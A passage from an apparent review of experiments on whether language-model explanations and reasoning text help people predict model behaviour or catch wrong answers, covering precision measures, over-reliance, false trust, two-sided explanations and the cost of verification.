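On StrategyQA, average precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5. For GPT-4, it was 81.1% with reasoning text and 83.9% with post-hoc explanations. In a second task, where the models chose the more helpful of two replies, precision ranged from 85.2% to 93.0%, though GPT-4 replaced the human reader in that task. Reasoning text was no better overall than post-hoc explanations, even though only reasoning text comes before the answer and can influence it.

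To check the measure, Chen and colleagues made models justify the answer they had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can detect a serious mismatch. But human ratings of plausibility barely correlated with precision (0.012). Disagreement among the raters doesn't explain this, since their plausibility ratings correlated with one another at 0.388.

Because the study had no round without explanations, precision doesn't show how much the explanations helped. People can often guess a model's answer to a yes/no question from general knowledge, so a precision of 80% might represent a large gain or none. Precision also ignores follow-ups for which people could infer nothing, which were about two in five on StrategyQA. Generality only partly makes up for this, because it measures how varied the remaining follow-ups are, not how many there are. An explanation that covers two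 very different follow-ups out of ten can score higher on generality than one that covers nine similar ones.

Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, extended the two measures to longer outputs from GPT-4 Turbo. Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary, so they split each explanation into small claims, for example that a summary should include the key event. Annotators then checked whether the new output contained what the explanation had led them to expect. Precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries and 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions. Here too, a baseline would help readers interpret the scores, since most people would expect a news summary to mention the key event without being told.

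### Fifty questions with seven follow-ups each

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing baseline of predictions made without an explanation. They used 50 StrategyQA questions, each with seven follow-ups. In the first round, 28 student volunteers saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up. They predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote down how they had decided. In the second round, they saw the same material with GPT-4's explanation, which was either reasoning text or a post-hoc explanation. Hong and Roth called the model a "robot" in the instructions and told participants to guess its answer even if they thought that answer was wrong or unreasonable.

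Three of the seven follow-ups came from language models, which had instructions to write questions whose answers a reader could guess from the original answer. Hong and Roth produced the other four by specific kinds of change:

- Added context puts supporting facts into the question.
- Word substitution replaces a key term with a related one, as when "a car" becomes "a sports car".
- Scale adjustment makes a claim stronger or weaker, as when "all birds" becomes "some birds".
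- A reversed assumption adds an imaginary condition meant to reverse the right answer. One original question asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. The follow-up asked the same thing about Oscars modified to the size, shape and weight of bowling pins.

| Follow-up | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
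| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Reversed assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Added context | 76% | 82% |
| Word substitution | 76% | 80% |
| Scale adjustment | 82% | 84% |
| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Explanations raised overall accuracy by 2 points, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700 (100 items for each of seven kinds of follow-up). If the two rounds were independent samples of that size, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 points. The error is probably smaller because both rounds used the same items, but the gain could still be due to chance. Hong and Roth acknowledge that their sample limits what they can say about small effects.

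Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 (moderately confident on the study's scale) to 4.38 (above confident), but participants were still wrong more than a third of the time. This could be worse than giving no explanation, because a confident auditor has less reason to run another test.

The kind of follow-up affected accuracy far more than the explanations did. One reason is that added context, word substitution and scale adjustment changed the model's answer only 35% to 40% of the time, compared with 50% to 53% for the other kinds. A participant who always predicted the original answer would therefore be right more often on those three. Participants did worse than chance on follow-ups with reversed assumptions.

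The choice of follow-up questions also affected how much the explanations appeared to help, with changes ranging from −2 to +6 points. These differences of a few predictions in 100 are too small to show which kind of follow-up best reveals a gain. Still, a researcher who used only follow-ups written by language models would have concluded that GPT-4's explanations did not help.

The participants' notes show that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. One explanation mentioned programmes that give eligible students free or cheaper school lunches, and a participant used this to predict GPT-4's answer about whether students are guaranteed lunch. Explanations helped less when the follow-up changed a condition they didn't discuss. For example, the explanation for the original bowling question said that Oscars and pins differ in shape and weight,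 that Oscars would probably be damaged, and that they exist to honour acting. Only the first objection disappears if someone modifies the Oscars, and readers can't tell from the text which objection mattered to the answer.

Some explanations led people to predict the model's answer incorrectly. One participant read an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth present these as cases in which persuasive details didn't determine the model's next answer.

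### Whether a second look explains the gain

The participants saw every item twice, and the explanations always came in the second round. They had more time to think about each question and more practice at the task, so some of the 2-point gain may have nothing to do with the explanations. A control group could settle this by doing both rounds without explanations. The gain would then be:

gain = (change in the group with explanations) − (change in the control group)

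The explanations would have contributed nothing if the control group also improved by 2 points, and more than 2 points if its accuracy fell because people got tired or careless. Repetition may also have raised confidence, but an increase of more than one point on a five-point scale seems too large to come from repetition alone.

Hase and Bansal also had no group that repeated the task without explanations. Their participants studied the examples twice and predicted the same items twice, so practice could have improved their scores. Hase and Bansal did check whether groups with unusually low scores in the first round had simply drifted back towards the average, and found that this did not account for the largest gains. But they did not rule out practice, so their claim that any improvement must come from the explanations is too strong. Yang and colleagues assigned different people to each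 condition. This rules out practice but usually requires more participants, because some people are better at the task than others.

### Learning about the question instead of the model

Hong and Roth ran the same test with language models as the readers. Explanations raised the average score by about 30 points for the weaker reader, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and by about 15 for the stronger reader, GPT-4.1. These results differ from the human result partly because model readers could decline to guess, which counted as an error, whereas people had to choose yes or no.

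When GPT-3.5 Turbo read GPT-4's reasoning text, its score on follow-up questions written by GPT-4 rose from 47.6% to 80.7%. Most of the improvement came from attempting more questions (91.4% instead of 56.6%), since accuracy on attempted questions rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%. On the items that people also judged, the predictions of people and model readers agreed only about 60% of the time, which is low for a yes/no question.

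Explanations did help model readers in one way that matters for auditing. Without an explanation, a reader may assume that the model will repeat its original answer. When that answer was wrong, GPT-4's explanations made model readers 20 to 30 points less likely to repeat it on follow-ups written by language models. The change was close to zero on reversed assumptions.

An explanation can also improve a reader's predictions by teaching them about the subject of the question rather than about the model. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested this by giving a language model one model's reasoning text and asking it to predict another model's answers. The three models being predicted answered questions about short passages, and some questions had no answer in the passage. Reasoning text from Llama 3 8B raised the reader's accuracy by 24.0 points when it predicted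 Llama's own answers, and by 18.2 points on average when it predicted the other two models' answers. So roughly three quarters of the gain came from information that was not specific to Llama. According to the reasoning text in one example, the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, so any competent model might decline to give a founding date for the latter.

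The same experiment showed that polishing an explanation can make it less useful. A fixed template that quoted the passage's most influential sentence raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points, depending on the model. When GPT-4o mini rewrote the selected evidence as one fluent sentence, accuracy rose by only about 2 points.

Studies with model readers also give conflicting results about which kind of explanation is best. In the passage experiment, reasoning text produced gains of 18 to 24 points, while post-hoc explanations produced only 3 to 4. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by contrast, the explanations that models wrote for users helped prediction more than their reasoning text, which was more than five times as long. Results also depend on the behaviour being explained. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined mistakes and unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts, and found that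 explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of five model readers. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

### Predicting the effect of deleting a sentence

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people who read a model's reasoning text can tell which earlier sentence a later one depends on. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B produced the texts while solving 15 simple arithmetic problems.

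To find the right answers, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the later sentence again. Let q be the problem and s₁ to sₜ₋₁ the sentences before the target sentence sₜ. The target depends on an earlier sentence s꜀ if the model writes something with a different meaning after s꜀ disappears:

M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≠ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s꜀)

The sentence immediately before the target was never a candidate, because the model would write it again. The models always generated the most probable next token, so random variation could not cause a difference. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences on a ten-point scale. The researchers counted a score of 2 or lower as a change and 8 or higher as no change, and excluded the scores in between.

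Each test question listed four earlier sentences, only one of which changed the target when deleted. Participants also saw the beginning of the replacement sentence as a hint. Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each and got 29.0% right on average, against 25% by chance. The best participant scored 48%. Education, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference.

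One question used this problem: James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, so how many metres does he run in a week? The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants could choose from four earlier sentences:

- A: an opening remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: a sentence proposing to understand the components first

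The right answer is C, although it contains no information about James. When the researchers deleted C, the model began with "So first, maybe I should find" instead of the target. B looks like the obvious choice because it contains the fact that the target repeats, but the target stayed the same when B was deleted. The original problem still contained the 60 metres.

Levy and colleagues also checked whether the most popular choice was more reliable than individual answers. On the 25 questions with high agreement, the majority was right 42% of the time according to the abstract and 40% according to the main text. The main text's figure must be the right one, because 10 correct answers out of 25 is 40% and no whole number of correct answers gives 42%. The most popular choice was right on 20 of all 50 questions, also 40%. The abstract's 42% would fit 21 of 50, so it may be a slightly different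 count for the whole set.

Twenty correct answers is clearly more than the 12 or 13 expected by chance, so the participants as a group understood something about the dependencies. But their accuracy differed greatly between the two models, at 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's text and 20.9% on Qwen3's, which is worse than guessing. On the Qwen3 questions, the natural reading seems to have led people to wrong answers.

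### Is deletion the right definition?

Levy and colleagues argue that readers who can't identify these dependencies will misunderstand how the model reached its answer. This is a reasonable concern for people who read the reasoning to find out what influences a model. But deletion shows only whether a sentence was necessary for what came next, and the model may have used a sentence even if it wasn't necessary. If the same fact appears in two places, deleting either one may change nothing, even if the model uses both. In the sprint example, the model may well have used B along with the original problem.

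A changed sentence may also have no effect on the answer. In another problem, a shopper buys 16 glasses at $5 each but pays only 60% of that price for every second glass. In its reasoning text, the model correctly worked out that the total was $64, and the target sentence was "Wait, is that right?" According to the deletion test, this sentence depended on the opening words, "Okay, let's see," because without them the model went straight to stating the total. This might interest someone studying when models double-check their work, but it doesn't help a shopper check whether $64 is right.

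Some dependencies may be nearly accidental, because a trivial deletion can switch the model between two continuations that are almost equally probable. Always choosing the most probable token makes such a result repeatable, but it doesn't make the deleted sentence important. Levy and colleagues excluded small differences in meaning, which doesn't exclude small differences in probability.

People did better on some questions where the dependency followed the arithmetic. In a problem about a dance class, the model wrote "Let me calculate 25% of 16" and later divided 16 by 4. Most participants correctly chose the first sentence as the one the later step depended on. So the average was low partly because the test included conversational filler, which people have good reason to ignore when they read an argument. A test closer to an auditor's needs would have people identify which deletions change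 the final answer, though very few might do so on problems this easy.

Even with these reservations, the result counts against reading the text as a record of which thought led to which. It is compatible with the gain that Hong and Roth measured, because the two tasks require different knowledge. A relevant fact or criterion in the explanation can be enough to predict the answer to a new yes/no question. The reader doesn't need to know which sentence caused which, or even which model wrote the text, as the experiment with swapped reasoning texts showed. Levy and colleagues' participants could not rely on facts in this way, because the deleted sentence might not contain any.

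The two results are also closer than they first appear. Hong and Roth's participants predicted 61.4% of the answers before they had read any explanation, and the explanations added only 2 points. Levy and colleagues' participants scored 4 points above chance on a four-option task and had no round without the reasoning text. Neither experiment shows that ordinary readers learn much about a model from its explanations.

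## Experiments in which people judge whether the model's answer is right

Prediction tests suit the auditor's job, but the loan officer mostly needs to check a single answer. In a checking test, people see a mix of a model's right and wrong answers, with or without explanations, and decide which answers to accept.

### Why overall accuracy is not enough

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong. Someone who sees only the answers accepts 42 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones. A judgement is correct if the person accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, so this person makes 42 + 18 = 60 correct judgements. Over-reliance is the share of wrong answers that the person accepts, which is 12 ÷ 30, or 40%.

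Now suppose each answer comes with an explanation that reads well but contains no clue about whether the answer is right. The person becomes readier to accept any answer, and takes 56 of the 70 right ones and 18 of the 30 wrong ones. That makes 56 + 12 = 68 correct judgements, which looks like an improvement. But over-reliance has risen to 60%, and the person is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A simple measure of that ability is:

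discrimination = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

It was 60% − 40% = 20 points without the explanations, and it is 80% − 60% = 20 points with them.

| | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Accuracy | Over-reliance | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | 42 | 12 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| With persuasive but uninformative explanations | 56 | 18 | 68% | 60% | 20 points |
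| With informative explanations | 56 | 6 | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Accepting everything | 70 | 30 | 70% | 100% | 0 points |

The uninformative explanations raise accuracy only because most of the model's answers are right. If an explanation raises acceptance of right and wrong answers by the same amount d, and p is the share of answers that are right, then:

change in accuracy = d × (2p − 1)

Suppose an explanation makes people accept right and wrong answers alike more often, by d = 20 percentage points. If the share of right answers, p, is 0.7, people's accuracy rises by 8 points. If half of the answers are right, accuracy stays the same, and if only 30% are right, it falls by 8 points. The same explanation can look useful in one experiment and harmful in another, depending on how many wrong answers the experimenter includes. Some experimenters make half of the answers wrong, so that accepting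 every answer scores no better than guessing. But people then face a model that fails far more often than they may expect, and how often they accept its wrong answers may not carry over to ordinary use.

To isolate the effect of an explanation, the comparison group must see the model's answer without the explanation. If that group sees only the question, any difference between the groups may come from seeing the answer.

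### Explanations compared with search results

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared explanations with the passages a search engine might return. They used 200 claims, half of them true, from a collection whose contributors wrote claims based on Wikipedia and worded them to fool other people. The researchers divided 80 crowdworkers into five groups of 16 and showed each group different material alongside the claims. Each worker judged 20 claims as true or false.

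GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations from the same ten Wikipedia passages that the search groups saw. Each ordinary explanation included a verdict on the claim, and 78% of these verdicts were right. The table gives the share of claims that people judged correctly.

| Material shown with the claim | Where GPT-3.5's verdict was right | Where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
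| Explanation with a verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Over all claims, accuracy was 59% with no help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanations. Reading an explanation took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for the passages. On these figures alone, the explanations seem more efficient.

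When GPT-3.5's explanation was wrong, people judged only 35% of the claims correctly, which is worse than chance. Because the task was true-or-false, this means they accepted 65% of the wrong verdicts. They accepted 87% of the right ones, a difference of 22 points. The people who read only the passages never saw GPT-3.5's verdicts, but their answers agreed with 79% of the right verdicts and 46% of the wrong ones, a difference of 33 points. The passages therefore helped people separate right verdicts from wrong ones better than GPT-3.5's explanations did.

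Anyone who copied every verdict without reading the explanations would have scored about 78%, slightly more than the people who read them. The study had no group that saw only the verdicts, so we can't tell whether the explanations persuaded people or whether a bare "true" or "false" would have had the same effect. Participants' notes suggest some of both. Some participants found the explanations convincing, especially those that quoted the passages, while others knew nothing about the topic and trusted the model.

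When people did catch a wrong explanation, the most common reason (40.7%) was that it contradicted itself. For example, one true claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 called this false, then stated that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and that his grave is in the Bronx. A reader can see without outside knowledge that these facts support the claim.

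Giving people the passages as well as the explanation did not clearly help. They spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, so they evidently read the passages. But when the explanation was wrong, they still judged only 43% of claims correctly, which was not significantly better than the 35% for explanations alone. Each participant saw only about four wrong explanations, however, so the study could have missed a sizeable improvement. The explanations and the passages also relied on the same search, which failed to find all the necessary evidence for 18.5% of the claims. GPT-3.5's verdicts were right for only 67.6% of those claims, compared with 80.4% of the rest, and people who checked those verdicts against the passages were missing the same evidence.

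Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, included the answer-only condition that Si and colleagues lacked. They first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, and noticed that participants looked for sources and treated contradictions in an explanation as a warning. In a controlled experiment, 308 people then answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, whose responses the researchers had prepared in advance. The researchers varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether the response had clickable sources.

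The explanations made people rely more on answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made people rely more on right answers, though less so than explanations did, and less on wrong ones. Sources therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, which a general increase in acceptance can't explain. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent. This last result is less certain because the contradictions arose naturally in the models' responses, so the questions that produced them may have differed from the others in other ways.

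### Problems too hard for the reader

If people can work out an answer themselves, they can ignore the explanation. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) therefore used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants had finished high school, so they knew enough to follow an explanation but probably not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Four of the problems were the same for everyone.

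The experiment had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning text, and a third saw a summary of that text by GPT-4o mini. The other two groups saw explanations that another model, DeepSeek-V3, had written after the fact. One of these groups saw arguments that the answer was right (post-hoc explanations), and the other saw arguments for and against it (two-sided explanations).

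Palod and colleagues' main measure was false trust:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

False trust is the number of wrong answers a person accepts divided by all the answers they accept, whereas over-reliance divides that number by all the wrong answers they see. In the 100-answer example, the person who saw answers alone accepted 54 answers, 12 of them wrong, so false trust was 22%. The uninformative explanations raised it only to 24%, but they raised over-reliance from 40% to 60%.

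| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| Post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Summary of reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |

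In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read the full reasoning text accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more of the wrong ones. They told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who read two-sided explanations did. People who read the summaries accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer-only group, a result that Palod and colleagues credit to two-sided explanations alone. These figures don't support a contrast as sharp as the one they draw, which is that reasoning text and post-hoc explanations persuade people without informing them, and only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

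False trust was highest when participants saw no explanation. Palod and colleagues attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but they recruited the same kind of participant for every condition and assigned them at random.

The experiment is also too small to rank the explanations. Each condition produced about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. Even if the judgements were independent, the difference between two acceptance rates would have a standard error of about 7 points. Over-reliance was 54.2% with two-sided explanations and 46.9% with answers alone, a gap of about the same size. The paper's results section reports no significance tests. The data are compatible with every kind of explanation helping somewhat or with none helping.

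Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They rated 83.0% of the post-hoc explanations positively, although DeepSeek-V3 wrote these and had no part in producing the answers, compared with 56.5% for DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning text. Feeling that they understood the model was a poor guide to whether participants had judged its answer correctly. When they found the reasoning text helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 55.8% of their judgments were correct. When they did not, they accepted 35.6%, and 66.7% of their judgments were correct.

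### Arguments for and against an answer

The two studies that tested two-sided explanations presented them differently. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, GPT-3.5 wrote one paragraph arguing that a claim was true and another arguing that it was false. Participants saw the paragraphs side by side without an overall verdict, so they could not just copy the model's answer. In the examination experiment, participants judged a particular answer and read about its merits and flaws.

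Two-sided explanations, which leave out the verdict, raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% when the ordinary explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the ordinary explanation was right. Both changes were statistically significant. GPT-3.5 was right far more often than wrong, so the drop in accuracy affected more claims than the gain. Weighting the two results by the share of right and wrong verdicts gives an overall accuracy of about 69%, below the 74% for ordinary explanations.

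The same figures show when two-sided explanations would come out ahead. They gained 21 points on wrong verdicts and lost 14 on right ones. If w is the share of verdicts that are wrong, the gain outweighs the loss when:

21 × w > 14 × (1 − w)

This holds when w is above 0.4, so two-sided explanations would raise overall accuracy only for a model wrong more than 40% of the time, assuming people's reactions stayed the same. Half of the answers in the examination experiment were wrong, which favours any method that makes people more sceptical.

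One of the false claims, that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in history for wins, shows why people with two-sided explanations often chose badly. GPT-3.5's supporting paragraph repeated the claim, and its opposing paragraph correctly stated that Torre ranks fifth. A reader without access to the records had only these two confident statements to choose between.

In 41.8% of their notes, participants described choosing the side with the stronger argument. In another 26.9%, they described cases where the two paragraphs agreed because GPT-3.5 had failed to argue for the wrong side. When asked to support a false claim about the only verified sled from the film *Citizen Kane*, for example, GPT-3.5 wrote that there was more than one sled. These failures tended to reveal which side was right. A more capable model that could argue fluently for either side might not give participants that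 clue.

Neither study shows that two-sided explanations are the best help for people who depend on the model most. In the examination experiment, participants who thought they might be able to solve a problem given more time judged 64.0% of answers correctly with two-sided explanations and 47.4% with the answer alone. Participants who had no idea how to solve the problem judged 56.7% correctly with two-sided explanations and 58.9% with the full reasoning text. In the fact-checking experiment, two-sided explanations were no better than the Wikipedia passages, which people could check the arguments against.

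### Reading the model's reasoning

Many chat products now display a model's reasoning text or a summary of it. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, tested whether this helps people solve problems. They preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses and plans before collecting the data. In the experiment, 559 people in the United States answered ten logical reasoning questions in the style of the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. They worked beside a chat window and had to consult the model at least once per question. The researchers chose questions on which the models were right 5 times out of 10.

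| | Answer only | Summary | Full reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 189 | 183 |
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b |
| Questions answered correctly | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Average overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Fernandes and colleagues predicted that both the reasoning summaries and the full reasoning text would raise scores. The summaries made no significant difference, and the full text lowered scores by about 0.7 questions. Both raised trust. All three groups greatly overestimated their scores, and those who read the full text did so the most.

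People were also poor at telling which of their own answers were right. On a scale from 0 to 100, their confidence was only 5 to 7 points higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. This gap did not differ significantly between the groups, so the reasoning text did not measurably help people tell when they were wrong.

The comparison between summaries and answers alone is the easiest to interpret, because GPT-5 produced both. Summaries raised trust without raising performance. The result for full reasoning text is harder to interpret. GPT-5 does not reveal its full reasoning, so the researchers used gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open-weight model that may write in a different style and make different kinds of mistake. These participants also saw the reasoning first and had to press a button to reveal the answer. Their lower score could be due to the length of the text, the model's style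 or the way the answer appeared.

This was also not strictly a checking test, because participants chose among five options. The published scores don't separate the questions the model got right from those it got wrong, so they don't give a rate of over-reliance. Someone who copied every answer from the model would have scored 5, and the group that read the full reasoning text came closest to that. About 35% of this group said the model was their main source of answers, compared with 27.5% of those who read summaries. But some people may have got lost, since about one in ten found the full text a burden and one participant asked the model to "dumb it down".

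*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether people can discount a model's reasoning when they know what it has left out. In the experiment, 752 people acted as hiring managers. For each candidate, they made a decision, saw a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro and then decided again. For the first 20 candidates, both the participants and the model had ratings of education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a rating of personality fit, which affected the right decision more than either of the other ratings. The researchers told participants that the model did not have this rating.

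Even with this warning, showing the reasoning increased agreement with the model. For the second set of candidates, participants' final decisions matched its recommendation 77.3% of the time without reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with long reasoning. Participants in every condition made more accurate decisions once they had the extra rating, but showing the reasoning reduced the gain from 18.2 points to 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with long reasoning.

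Part of this difference may arise because showing the reasoning had already modestly improved decisions when the participants and the model had the same information, which left less room for improvement later. The increase in agreement does not depend on that comparison, however. Laziness alone is also unlikely to explain it, because people had to commit to their own decision before they saw the model's.

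### Persuasive wording, length and confidence

If explanations mainly increase acceptance, their style might matter more than their content. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied the style in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. GPT-4o predicted from personal details whether someone earned more than a certain amount, or whether a student would pass a course. It explained its predictions in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Another group saw only the predictions. The 320 participants each made 20 decisions and learned after every one whether they had been correct.

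Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the explanation styles, or between any style and the predictions alone. But they followed the model significantly more often when it gave neutral explanations than when it gave none. Persuasive explanations showed a similar but weaker pattern, and extremely persuasive ones had less effect, perhaps because people distrusted their exaggerated language. They also slowed people down.

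An analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance suggests that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, which would be enough to explain why accuracy stayed flat. But even an equal rise in reliance on right and wrong predictions would barely have changed accuracy. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, so by the formula above, a 5-point rise in acceptance of all its predictions would have raised accuracy by only 2 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. These explanations all supported the model's actual prediction, unlike the deliberately deceptive ones that other researchers have tested.

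Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations also made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. But in the hiring experiment, long reasoning produced no more agreement than brief reasoning, so the effect of length may depend on the task or on what the short version contains.

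In *Seeing the reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an online study of 68 people, expressions of certainty made participants more likely to take a model's advice on factual questions, and expressions of uncertainty made them less likely to. Participants also took more advice when the model's reasoning was correct than when it was incorrect. A tone of certainty is useful only if the model sounds more certain when it is more likely to be right.

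### The cost of verifying an answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps with a single decision only if it lets the person verify the answer. This could account for these results, since it predicts that sources will help and that fluent reasons will often fail. To support their argument, Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier experiments and asked whether explanations had led to complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone.

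By their classification, 24 of the results involved explanations that did not let people verify the answer, such as lists of influential facts in predictions of reoffending. In 21 of these, the person and the AI together did not outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In the other three they did, but they also did when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The remaining five results came from tasks including mazes, trivia questions and questions about Wikipedia, with explanations that did allow verification. In all five, the person and the AI together outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone.

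The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, and some of the classifications were matters of judgement. For example, they classified free-text reasons for answers about long documents as unverifiable in one experiment but as verifiable in another, where people could question the model. Someone who didn't know the results might have classified some of the explanations differently.

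Fok and Weld also explain why showing people how a model reached its answer so rarely exposes its errors. A model can make a bad decision for a plausible reason, so nothing looks wrong. It can also reach the right answer for a bad reason, and a person who notices the bad reason may reject the answer. Even a person who avoids that mistake still has to solve the problem from the beginning.

Verification can be partial, and what it requires depends on the question. In the maze example, a drawing of 90% of the route would still save a person most of the work. If the maze has three exits and the question is which is nearest, a route to one exit doesn't show that the others are farther away, so Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest route to each. They offer both claims as conjectures, not experimental results.

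Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat verification as a matter of costs and benefits. A person can solve the problem alone, check the AI's answer or accept it without checking. Accepting it takes no effort but risks a mistake. In simplified form, checking is worthwhile when:

value of a correct decision × increase in the chance of being correct > cost of checking

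In the examination experiment, for example, a correct judgement earned 25 cents, and half of the answers were wrong. A perfect check would have raised the chance of being correct from 50% by guessing to 100%, so it was worth 12.5 cents on average. Few people would spend ten minutes working through an advanced physics problem for that amount.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account in five studies with 731 people, who worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers as often with explanations as without them. On harder mazes, which took more effort to solve alone, explanations reduced this over-reliance. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced it more. Over-reliance also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers, which suggests that it is partly a choice. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on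 explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

The effort of checking an answer could explain many disappointing results elsewhere. Reading a model's justification for an answer about a short passage may take as long as reading the passage, so the justification saves no effort. But mazes are unusually easy to check. The maze studies show that effort matters when people can check the answer. They don't show that making a free-text explanation shorter or clearer would help people catch more errors if it still gave them no way to check the answer.

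Most of the newer results fit both accounts. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources gave people a way to check an answer and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Explanations alone reduced reliance on wrong answers only when they contained a contradiction, which a reader can find without consulting another source. When the model predicted whether a student would pass a course, no explanation could verify the prediction, and the narratives increased reliance without improving accuracy.

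Vasconcelos and colleagues predict that over-reliance falls as explanations become easier to understand, so a long text that takes effort to read and doesn't settle the answer should fail to reduce it. Fernandes and colleagues take the cost account to predict the opposite, that explanations requiring more effort will reduce over-reliance. They therefore present their results as evidence against the account, because their longest text went with the worst scores. Those results fit the prediction Vasconcelos and colleagues make, but they aren't strong evidence for the cost account, because people who read the full text did not report a significantly greater workload than the others, and because overestimating one's own score is different from accepting a wrong answer.

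The fact-checking experiment fits this account less well. People who had both the passages and the explanation took slightly longer than people who had only the passages, so they had already spent the time that checking requires. But when the explanation was wrong, they judged 43% of claims correctly, compared with 54% for people who had only the passages. The groups were small, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, making checking easier will not be enough, because a wrong verdict can influence how people read the evidence against it.

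The examination experiment is the hardest to reconcile with Fok and Weld's theory. Palod and colleagues chose problems whose answers participants could not verify, yet participants told right answers from wrong ones better with every kind of explanation than with the answer alone. If a larger experiment confirmed this, Fok and Weld could reply that verification comes in degrees, and that a high-school graduate may recognise a faulty step in a solution without being able to solve the problem. That is plausible, but if any explanation that helps counts as one that allowed some verification, no result could contradict the theory. To test it, researchers would need to measure how much easier an explanation makes checking before they find out whether it helps.

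Fernandes and colleagues propose an experiment that would compare two kinds of questions within the same task. For one kind, people could confirm the answer with one click, using a calculator, a software test or a search. For the other, they could not confirm it.

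## Experiments in which people look for errors in step-by-step reasoning

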